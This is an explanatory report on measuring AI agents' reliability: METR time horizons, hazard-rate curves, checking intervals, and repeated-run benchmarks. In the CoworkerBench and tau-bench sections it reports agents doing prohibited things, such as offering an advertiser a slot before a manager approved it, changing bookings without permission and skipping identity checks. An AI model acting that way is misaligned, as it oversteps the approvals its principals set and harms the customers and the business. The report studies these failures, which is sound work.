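To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which it was already doing, and in what order people did them. For the first two, they used human ratings of AI exposure and Anthropic's data on how people use its chatbot, Claude. They linked both to O*NET, a US database that divides the 872 occupations in their sample into about 18,000 tasks. AI could help with 44% of these tasks and was already doing 13%.

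O*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. They also used the Process Classification Framework (PCF) of the benchmarking organisation APQC, in which practitioners have recorded the order of 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes. The PCF has no data on AI use, so they gave each step the labels of the O*NET task with the most similar wording, if the match was close enough. Only 4% of PCF steps ended up labelled as done by AI.

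The model predicts that steps done by AI will be next to each other. Runs of such steps averaged 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the PCF. Both averages are higher than those from randomly shuffled steps, but even if each run were a true chain, it would usually contain only one or two steps.

Demirer and colleagues then compared similar tasks in different occupations. If AI did the step immediately before or after a task, the chance that it also did the task was about 11 percentage points higher. The difference fell to between four and six points when they compared tasks within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. After those adjustments, whether AI did a step two places away made no detectable difference. When they counted only tasks for which people mostly gave Claude direct instructions, which Anthropic classes as automation, the effects were smaller and often not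 statistically significant.

The evidence on fragmentation is mixed. With the share of exposed steps held constant, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower in PCF processes whose exposed steps were one standard deviation more scattered. In O*NET, it was only 0.01 to 0.09 lower, and none of the estimates was distinguishable from zero. The February 2026 abstract from Demirer and colleagues reports the fragmentation effect for jobs without mentioning the weak O*NET results. In the October version, they suggest that the effect appears only in the PCF because practitioners recorded the order of steps there, whereas the O*NET order is a guess.

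That guess is a weakness in all the O*NET results. A language model might put tasks side by side because they sound alike, and people tend to use AI for similar tasks, so runs of AI work could appear without any chaining. Demirer and colleagues found much the same results with ten other prompts, and their method recovered the known order of other processes "to a substantial degree". The PCF avoids this problem, but the matching procedure could give neighbouring steps the same label because their wording is similar.

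Neither dataset records whether a person checked the work between steps, which is a more serious limitation for judging autonomy. Someone who asks Claude to analyse some data, reads the result and then asks for a report has used AI for two consecutive steps, but not in a chain. The data also come from chatbot conversations in an index Anthropic published in 2025, rather than from logs of agents working through long jobs. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. The tests are consistent with chaining, but they don't measure how much unchecked work people were leaving to AI.

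### How far the same average can mislead

The average success rate overstates how much autonomy an agent can be trusted with when Kremer's assumptions hold: every task is necessary, one done badly spoils the rest, and nobody can reject the result and try again. The average understates that autonomy when one easy check reliably reveals any failure, a retry has a fresh chance of success, and failed attempts do little harm. The order of the steps can make the average too high or too low a guide, because a few weak steps may split the work into separate chains or may be included in one chain with reliable neighbours.

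The chain formula gives a sense of how large these errors can be. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of steps in a long workflow, and a person must decide how many steps to let it do between checks. If each check takes the same amount of human time and a failure means repeating only the steps since the last check, checking every 19 or 20 steps takes the least human time. People often cite the agent's 36% chance of completing a 20-step job as a reason not to trust agents, yet checking after every step would take about seven and a half times as much human time. An agent that succeeded at 99% of steps could go about 100 steps between checks, with about a 37% chance of completing them all.

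The best interval becomes much shorter if failures do damage before the person finds them. The table keeps the success rate at 95% per step and adds a fixed penalty for each failed attempt.

| Damage from each failed attempt | Cheapest number of steps between checks | Chance that all of them succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 or 20 | 36–38% |
| Equal to 10 checks | 7 | 70% |
| Equal to 100 checks | 3 | 86% |
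| Equal to 1,000 checks | 1 | 95% |

The agent is equally good in every row, but the amount of work it should do between checks varies about twentyfold. When failures are that expensive, doing the work by hand may be cheaper than any of these plans. The formula no longer applies if a failure can't be retried.

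## Statistical models of how success falls with task length

The calculation of how many steps to leave between checks assumed that an agent fails at 5% of steps, however long the job is. Testing that assumption requires success rates on tasks of many lengths. The best-known data come from METR, which timed people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents.

### How METR measures a time horizon

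An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks include picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes three seconds, and making a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

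Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, or a researcher's estimate for the 21 tasks without such times. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

Here t is the task's length, T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic (S-shaped) on a logarithmic time axis. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

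The method in effect converts an agent's average success rate into a horizon, the length of task that the agent can do half the time. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings, each doubling of the horizon adds only about six percentage points to the average. The average would therefore rise modestly and steadily while the horizon grew exponentially.

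The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Across the models, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5, which came out a few months later, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). So raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the length of task that GPT-5 could handle by a factor of more than five.

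An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could behave like either agent A or agent B in the earlier two-agent example. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so if every task were a coin flip, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64. GPT-5 therefore resembles agent B more than agent A, at least on two-hour tasks.

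### The estimates in late 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If 50% horizons are still four to six times as long as 80% horizons, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of between 4.5 and 7 hours.

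METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27 hours shouldn't be taken to cover work of this kind.

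Even for software, a horizon depends heavily on whose working time is used to measure task length. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. On those ratios, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of work by someone who knows the code well. Horizons differ even more between fields. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

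Long tasks have also been scarce, which makes the estimates for the best models imprecise. *how to game the metr plot*, a blog post, counted only 14 tasks one to four hours long in the data behind the 2025 estimates. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For its successor, Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its old task set could not reliably measure above 16 hours, and the November update added longer tasks.

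### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR's January note points out that some work, especially where mistakes are damaging and hard to spot, is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. A 99% horizon would be far more useful for deciding how much of that work to leave to an agent, but METR doesn't publish one.

The main obstacle to measuring a 99% horizon is the number of tasks required, which the note estimates at about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, and with only 50 tasks a perfect record is more likely than not. Current agents would reach 99% only on very short tasks, and METR finds short tasks harder to design and time.

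Faulty tasks would also do more damage. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no agent can score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon comes out as zero. This could easily happen. In the 2025 paper, human professionals succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks lasting between one and 30 seconds, so they would have no measurable 99% horizon either.

The 80% horizon has a milder version of the same weakness. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, T50 and β, so results on long tasks also affect its shape for short ones. If an agent gets better at long tasks that it usually fails, the fitted curve can flatten and the agent's 80% horizon can fall, even though the agent does no worse on short tasks.

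### A constant chance of failure

Without measurements at 99% success, a forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the curve relating success to task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed the simplest assumption, a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far.

Call this rate λ and cut a task of length t into many small pieces that must all succeed. By the approximation given earlier for series systems, the whole task succeeds with a chance of e^(−λt). The chance of success must be one half when t equals T50, so λ = ln 2 / T50 and

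S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. This is the series-system formula without any need to decide what counts as a step. An hour's work has the same chance of success whether it consists of one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones, and doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success.

T50 is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive material, and it fixes every other horizon. The horizon for a success rate p is

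Tp = T50 × log2(1/p)

That makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon 1/69.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. A constant hazard predicts that a model's 50% horizon will be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was about 4, and Ord attributed the difference to noise. That was reasonable for one model, but Kwa and colleagues reported ratios of four to six across their models. Noise is a less likely explanation when the ratios are all above the predicted 3.1.

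Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, the engineers' arithmetic for missiles would apply fairly directly to agents.

### A hazard that falls with length

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time:

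S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rate falls as t increases if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. This agrees well with the original gap between horizons, since 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons correspond to κ values from 0.82 to 0.63.

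In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. The finding that κ was significantly below 1 for every model persuaded Ord more than the better fit did, because an extra adjustable parameter always improves a curve's fit a little.

The revision raises predicted success on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. With a κ of 0.7, an agent has a 16% chance of completing a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. Short tasks will matter most to anyone deciding what to leave unsupervised, and on a task a tenth as long as the horizon, the agent's chance is 87% instead of 93%.

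Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people, and suggests that they are better at correcting their own errors, so someone who gets through the first few minutes rarely fails later. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Ord had already pointed out, the human data pool people of different abilities, and mixing strong and weak workers would lower κ even if nobody corrected any errors. METR also says that people often failed its tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

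The phrase "as a task goes on" is also slightly misleading, because the data record whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes a person, but not when in the run the agent went wrong. Hamilton and Ord infer the falling hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones, and Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data.

### Easy and hard tasks in one average

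Ord's first essay mentioned in a footnote that the hazard rate could appear to fall without any change in the agent's behaviour. Some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human work. If each task had a different constant hazard rate, the average across tasks would still appear to fall.

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 50% of the hard ones and 93% of the easy ones, for an average of 72%. On two-hour tasks, the average is 56%. If the hazard were constant, the two-hour average would be the square of the one-hour average, or about 51%. The averages imply a 28% chance of failing in the first hour, but a run that reaches the tenth hour has a 7% chance of failing during it, because nearly all the runs that last that long are on easy tasks.

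METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that difficulty varies widely among tasks of similar length, since some were certain successes and others certain failures. The results don't prove that the hazard within each task is constant, and agents may also recover better in some long tasks than in short ones. But a κ below 1 is poor evidence of recovery when differences in difficulty alone could produce it.

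The explanation matters for deciding how far to trust an agent. In the example, the 50% horizon for the whole mixture is 2.6 hours and the 99% horizon is 1.6 minutes, a ratio of nearly 100 instead of 69. If someone could identify the easy tasks beforehand, the 99% horizon for those would be 8.7 minutes, more than five times as long, with no improvement in the agent. Better recovery from errors would require changing the agent or its tools.

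The cause of the declining hazard rate also affects how far the Weibull curve can be trusted for very short tasks. When κ is below 1, the curve's hazard rate rises without limit as task length approaches zero, but the hazard rate of a mixture of constant-hazard tasks never exceeds the average of the tasks' rates. If mixing is the cause, the Weibull curve will therefore be too pessimistic about sufficiently short tasks.

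### How far 99% lags behind 50%

If all horizons double every D months, the horizon for a success rate p reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon does, by

D × log2(T50 / Tp) months

Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a gap of 6.1 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches a given task length 22 months after the 50% horizon does. With a κ of 0.7, the ratio is about 1/420 and the delay is 31 months. The table applies several curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The logistic curve in the last row has the same 80% horizon as the Weibull curve with a κ of 0.7.

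| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Months until the 99% horizon reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 22 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 24 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 5.3 hours | 3.8 minutes | 31 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 37 |
| Logistic | 5.3 hours | 7.6 minutes | 28 |

A forecaster who concluded from the 27-hour horizon that agents could now be left alone with 27-hour jobs would be two to three years early for work that needs 99% reliability. For work that needs only 90%, the delay is about 10 months under a constant hazard and 14 months with a κ of 0.7. These delays assume a single attempt that nobody checks, so they could be much shorter where the work is easy to check.

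The logistic and Weibull curves differ most on short tasks. As task length t shrinks, the failure rate falls in proportion to t^β on the logistic curve and t^κ on the Weibull curve, and the fitted β is usually larger than κ. On a six-minute task, the agent in the table would fail about 0.3% of the time under a constant hazard, 0.8% under the logistic curve and 1.4% under the Weibull curve with a κ of 0.7. All three rates would look excellent on a benchmark, but an office that ran a thousand such tasks a day would have about three failures to deal with under a constant hazard and 14 under the Weibull curve.

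METR's data are not enough to tell which curve is right. Hamilton compared the two on 14 models, and each fitted better on seven. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it explains more plausibly how failures happen, and he reads Hamilton's fits as giving it a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the logistic curve's. In the table the difference is only a factor of two, because both curves have the same 80% horizon. If two curves had the same 50% horizon but differed by a factor of 20 at 99%, they would also have to differ by a factor of about two at 80%, where METR has some data. The disagreement over 99% horizons may therefore be smaller than Ord suggests, although either figure leaves them very uncertain.

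All of these curves could be wrong for tasks of a few minutes, where most of the 99% horizons in the table fall. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. If so, an agent that reached 99% on two-minute tasks would be close to 99% on half-hour tasks too. A 99% horizon could therefore stay below two minutes for a long time and then jump to half an hour within a few months.

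#### Many short tasks and one long one

If the hazard falls during a task, one long task is also no longer equivalent to several short ones of the same total length. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task. Under a constant hazard, this distinction wouldn't affect the chance of finishing everything without a failure.

With a κ of 0.7, the 27-hour agent has a 71% chance of completing a single ten-hour task. It succeeds at 93% of one-hour tasks, so its chance of completing ten of them without a failure is only 50% if failures are independent. A constant hazard would give 77% in both cases. An office workflow of many small, unrelated jobs can therefore be riskier than the agent's time horizon suggests, even when the whole workflow would take a person much less time than that horizon.

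### Whether the trend holds at higher reliability

In response to concerns about the 50% threshold, METR argues that the choice makes little difference to the trend. The 2025 paper found that 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow similarly. Ord's first model would explain this, because halving a constant hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. Horizons would also all grow by the same factor under a Weibull curve if κ stayed fixed, and Hamilton found no sign that κ changed as models became more capable.

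If this is right, a forecast based on 50% success has the correct rate of progress but is off on the date by a fixed number of doublings, so faster progress shortens the delay. At seven months per doubling, the 99% horizon would have trailed the 50% horizon by 43 months under a constant hazard and by 61 months with a κ of 0.7. At 3.6 months per doubling, both delays would be about half as long.

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so their similar doubling times are not fully independent. Nguyen and Fithian provide better support. They compared METR's method, which gives each model its own slope, with one that gives all models the same slope, and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. On a logistic curve, a shared slope means the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same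 for every model.

Some signs point the other way. Ord noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 had an outstanding 50% horizon but only an average 80% one, and couldn't explain why. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that 80% horizons in OpenAI's and Google's own work are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart, and that OpenAI's has grown more slowly.

The more serious doubt is whether a trend in 50% and 80% horizons applies to the 99% horizon. Suppose an agent fails 2% of tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction. Those failures would barely affect its 50% or 80% horizon, but the agent would have no 99% horizon, however many times its T50 doubled. To have one, it would need to stop making that kind of mistake, and METR's trend can't be used to predict when that might happen.

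#### Errors in the level

Reanalyses of METR's data mostly find much more uncertainty about how long the time horizons are than about how fast they grow. The blog post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* accounts for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. It estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty that takes a person 21 minutes. For a task drawn at random, the estimated length at the same success rate was 0.8 minutes. METR's own estimate was 15 minutes.

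People who work on METR's estimates replied that the logistic curve already reflects much of this variation, because METR fits it to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard. One of them, whose similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, suspected that the post treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The objection seems good, and the very low figure is probably too pessimistic. But even the post's forecasts, which predate the November update, move the date of a one-month 80% horizon by only 11 to 20 months, depending on the assumed shape of growth.

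Some corrections are smaller. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that fixing a mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At the current pace, horizons grow enough to offset a 20% cut in little more than a month.

The human times are another source of error, since METR treats them as exact even where they rest on one or two people or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Allowing for the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons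 by a factor of 2.3.

At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only about four months, while the choice between a 50% and a 99% success rate shifts it by two years or more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend itself. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than METR's figures show.

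## Experiments that run the same task several times

A time horizon summarises an agent's results on many tasks of similar length. Someone who wants to hand over one job needs to know whether the agent will get it right every time, and the most direct way to find out is to have the agent do it repeatedly. A single run gives only a pass or a fail, but several runs of each task show which tasks the agent always completes and which it completes sometimes or never, and therefore how closely it resembles agent A or agent B.

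Yao and colleagues introduced this kind of test for agents in 2024, with τ-bench and pass^k. The customer's goal and the database were the same in every run, but a language model generated the customer's messages, so each conversation was a little different. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but about 25% on all eight runs. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, it would have completed only 2% on all eight, so even in 2024 the agent was fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

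Repetition also helped to find faulty tasks. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo attempt each retail task more than 40 times, then checked the tasks with few or no successes for ambiguous instructions.

### Fifteen models and five runs of each task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA's 165 tasks and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers.

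The researchers then changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users while keeping the meaning. In another test, a fifth of tool calls ran into simulated faults such as timeouts. A further test changed the data format, for example by giving a flight time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of the run for broken rules.

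Rabanser and colleagues group their measures into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents on some of these measures, using scores from the project's results page, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

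| Measure | Agent with 16.7% accuracy | Agent with 80.0% accuracy | Range for all 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on every run | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |
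| No rules broken | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67–0.99 |

Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. They used a similar mix of actions from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Differences in order and cost matter to an auditor or a budget manager, but they don't affect the chance that a job is done correctly.

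The agents were highly robust to the changes tested, except rewording. The robustness score is an agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, so an agent that passes 80% of the original tasks and scores 0.90 on rewording would pass 72% of the reworded ones. Average success on a benchmark's original wording will therefore overstate how well some agents serve customers who type carelessly.

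The high scores for handling faults are less informative. Agents may well cope with frequent faults, but in this test automatic retries hid most faults from them. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, each affected call gets up to three retries, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three fail, which happens to about one affected call in ten, or 2% of all calls.

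One aspect of predictability has improved. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches their actual success rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was even consistently underconfident on GAIA, but all the agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. For most models on τ-bench, accepting only the results with the highest confidence ratings would have worked no better than accepting results at random. A manager could use good calibration to estimate how many of the day's results were wrong, but not to identify which ones.

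The clearest improvement was in safety. The most recent models broke far fewer of τ-bench's rules, such as those against changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. GPT-4o judged these cases, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges also have reliability problems.

### A consistency score that can fall as agents improve

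The measure of whether an agent gets the same outcome on every run gives a perfect score even to an agent that always fails, because it depends only on how much the outcomes vary. For a task with success rate p, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

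The score for a task also equals twice the chance that two runs have the same outcome, minus 1. It is 0.64 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when p is 0.5. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task therefore ends with the score it started with.

Outcome consistency on Princeton's results page roughly follows the U shape that the formula would produce. It averages 0.73 for the three agents with accuracy below 30%, 0.66 for the five between 40% and 55%, and 0.81 for the five above 70%. Rabanser and colleagues noticed the same effect within GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them.

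Because of a statistical error, an earlier version of the formula gave a score of zero to any task that didn't have the same outcome on all five runs. Readers spotted the mistake, and four successes in five now score 0.36. The general finding that reliability improved much less than accuracy still held after the formula was corrected, newer models were added, and several ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers were blocked.

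The U shape can't fully explain that finding, since outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability index. But another ninth measures whether the agent takes similar actions each time, which many users won't care about. One third of the index measures robustness, where most agents already score above 0.9 and have little room to improve. Pass^k is a better guide to how many jobs an agent can be trusted with, because it never falls when the agent's chance of success on a task rises.

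#### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that reliability needn't be measured separately because models will become reliable once they are capable enough. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from 100% on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models reach 100%, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as agents A and B do.

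The reply is right about models with middling scores, but the objection gets stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent that averages 99% must have a pass^8 between 92% and 99%, so the average alone narrowly limits how often it can fail to repeat its successes. The point about harder benchmarks is also less relevant to a particular job. An agent could become dependable at handling a shop's refunds while still scoring poorly on the latest benchmarks, because the refunds don't get harder when the benchmarks do.

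### Three workdays in the same job

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in a simulated organisation, with AI models playing their coworkers. It has 100 tasks in 60 occupations. The technical work is deliberately easy, and the hard part is knowing whose approval to get, what to tell a customer and what to keep private. Tasks have about six requirements on average, and an agent must meet all of them to pass.

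The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it solved 84.0% of tasks at least once and 50.0% every time. The table compares these results with those of two imaginary agents with the same average. One, like agent A, has the same chance of success on every task. The other, like agent B, always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

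| | Same chance on every task | GPT-6.2 Astra | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on all three runs | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| Solved on one or two runs | 65% | 34% | 0% |
| Never solved | 3% | 16% | 32% |

The first column comes from multiplication (0.682³ is about 32%). GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its failures clustered in certain tasks, so more of the other tasks had no failures. Barres and colleagues measure this clustering by how often two runs of the same task have the same outcome. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the outcomes matched 77.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% expected by chance. The agent therefore scores 0.47 on a scale where the first imaginary agent scores 0 and the second scores 1.

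Taking the 68% average as the share of these jobs that GPT-6.2 Astra can do every time would overestimate that share by at least 18 percentage points, and cubing the average would underestimate it by the same amount. Only repeated runs could have revealed these errors.

The share of tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra can complete reliably is probably below 50%, because three successes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will complete it three times in a row about half the time. So GPT-6.2 Astra would sometimes fail on some of the tasks it solved all three times if it tried each of them twenty times.

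Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, shows the problem with outcome consistency in practice. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra averaged 50.0%, solved 40% of tasks every time and never solved 39%. GPT-6.2 Astra is better on all three measures. Yet on these three runs, its outcome consistency is lower, at 0.70 against 0.81 by the formula Rabanser and colleagues used, because many tasks moved from never solved to sometimes solved.

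GPT-6.2 Astra solved 50.0% of tasks on all three runs, the same share that GPT-6 Astra had solved on average, so on this benchmark success on all three runs was roughly one release behind average success. The margin of error is wide (the 95% interval for the 50.0% figure runs from 40.4% to 59.6%), and a stricter requirement would mean a longer delay.

#### Failures that broke a prohibition

GPT-6.2 Astra failed 92 workdays, and in 54 of those it did something the task prohibited. Those 54 were about 18% of all scored workdays. Of the 32 tasks it solved on some runs but not others, 16 had at least one failed run in which it did something prohibited.

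In one of these tasks, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra met every requirement in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer. The advertiser had already received the emails, so running the task again wouldn't have undone the mistake.

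Barres and colleagues ran nine models at two levels of reasoning effort. The higher level reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but reduced actions the agents shouldn't have taken by only 10%. Average success can therefore rise mainly because agents finish more of the work, while the mistakes that most call for a person to approve actions beforehand decrease less.

Other models also had trouble recognising these failures. Barres and colleagues asked five models to judge completed workdays without seeing the list of requirements. Four of the five objected to between 22% and 38% of the failed workdays. On the two failed runs of the advertiser task, the models approved the agent's work every time.

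The 50.0% figure comes from tasks harder than ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed at least once. It therefore doesn't measure the share of ordinary office jobs that an agent can do dependably. Professionals working without AI fully passed only 6.2% of their workdays, but they were new to each company and had a clock running eight times faster than normal. Errors by the AI judge are more likely to overstate the agents' success than to understate it. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on eight of 150 runs, all of which the judge had passed and the reviewers failed.

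### Why repeated runs diverge

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied why agents sometimes fail tasks they have completed before. They used OSWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer using its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent running on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. They tested three possible explanations: randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan.

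Removing the randomness in how a model chooses its words, an obvious possible cause of variation between runs, had mixed effects. The share of tasks completed on all three runs rose for two small models, from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third, Qwen. For all three, this share was still lower than the average success rate, which agrees with the variation that Rabanser and colleagues found with randomness set to zero.

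Small changes in the computer's appearance that didn't affect the task also mattered for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55.7% of tasks on all three runs when two of the runs had these changes, compared with 61.2% when nothing changed. The drop for GPT-5 was smaller and could have been chance, and Kimi 2.5's rate hardly changed.

Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grading program would accept, then ran each one three times. The table gives the average success rate and pass^3 before and after the rewrite.

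| Model | Average, original | Average, clarified | pass^3, original | pass^3, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained about twice as much in pass^3 as in its average, so clarification mainly turned occasional successes into regular ones. For GPT-5, both figures rose by similar amounts. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from instructions with several reasonable readings, only one of which the grader accepts. Users can reduce this problem by explaining what they want. But the researchers could see the grading rules when they rewrote the tasks, while a real user may not realise a request is ambiguous until the result comes back wrong.

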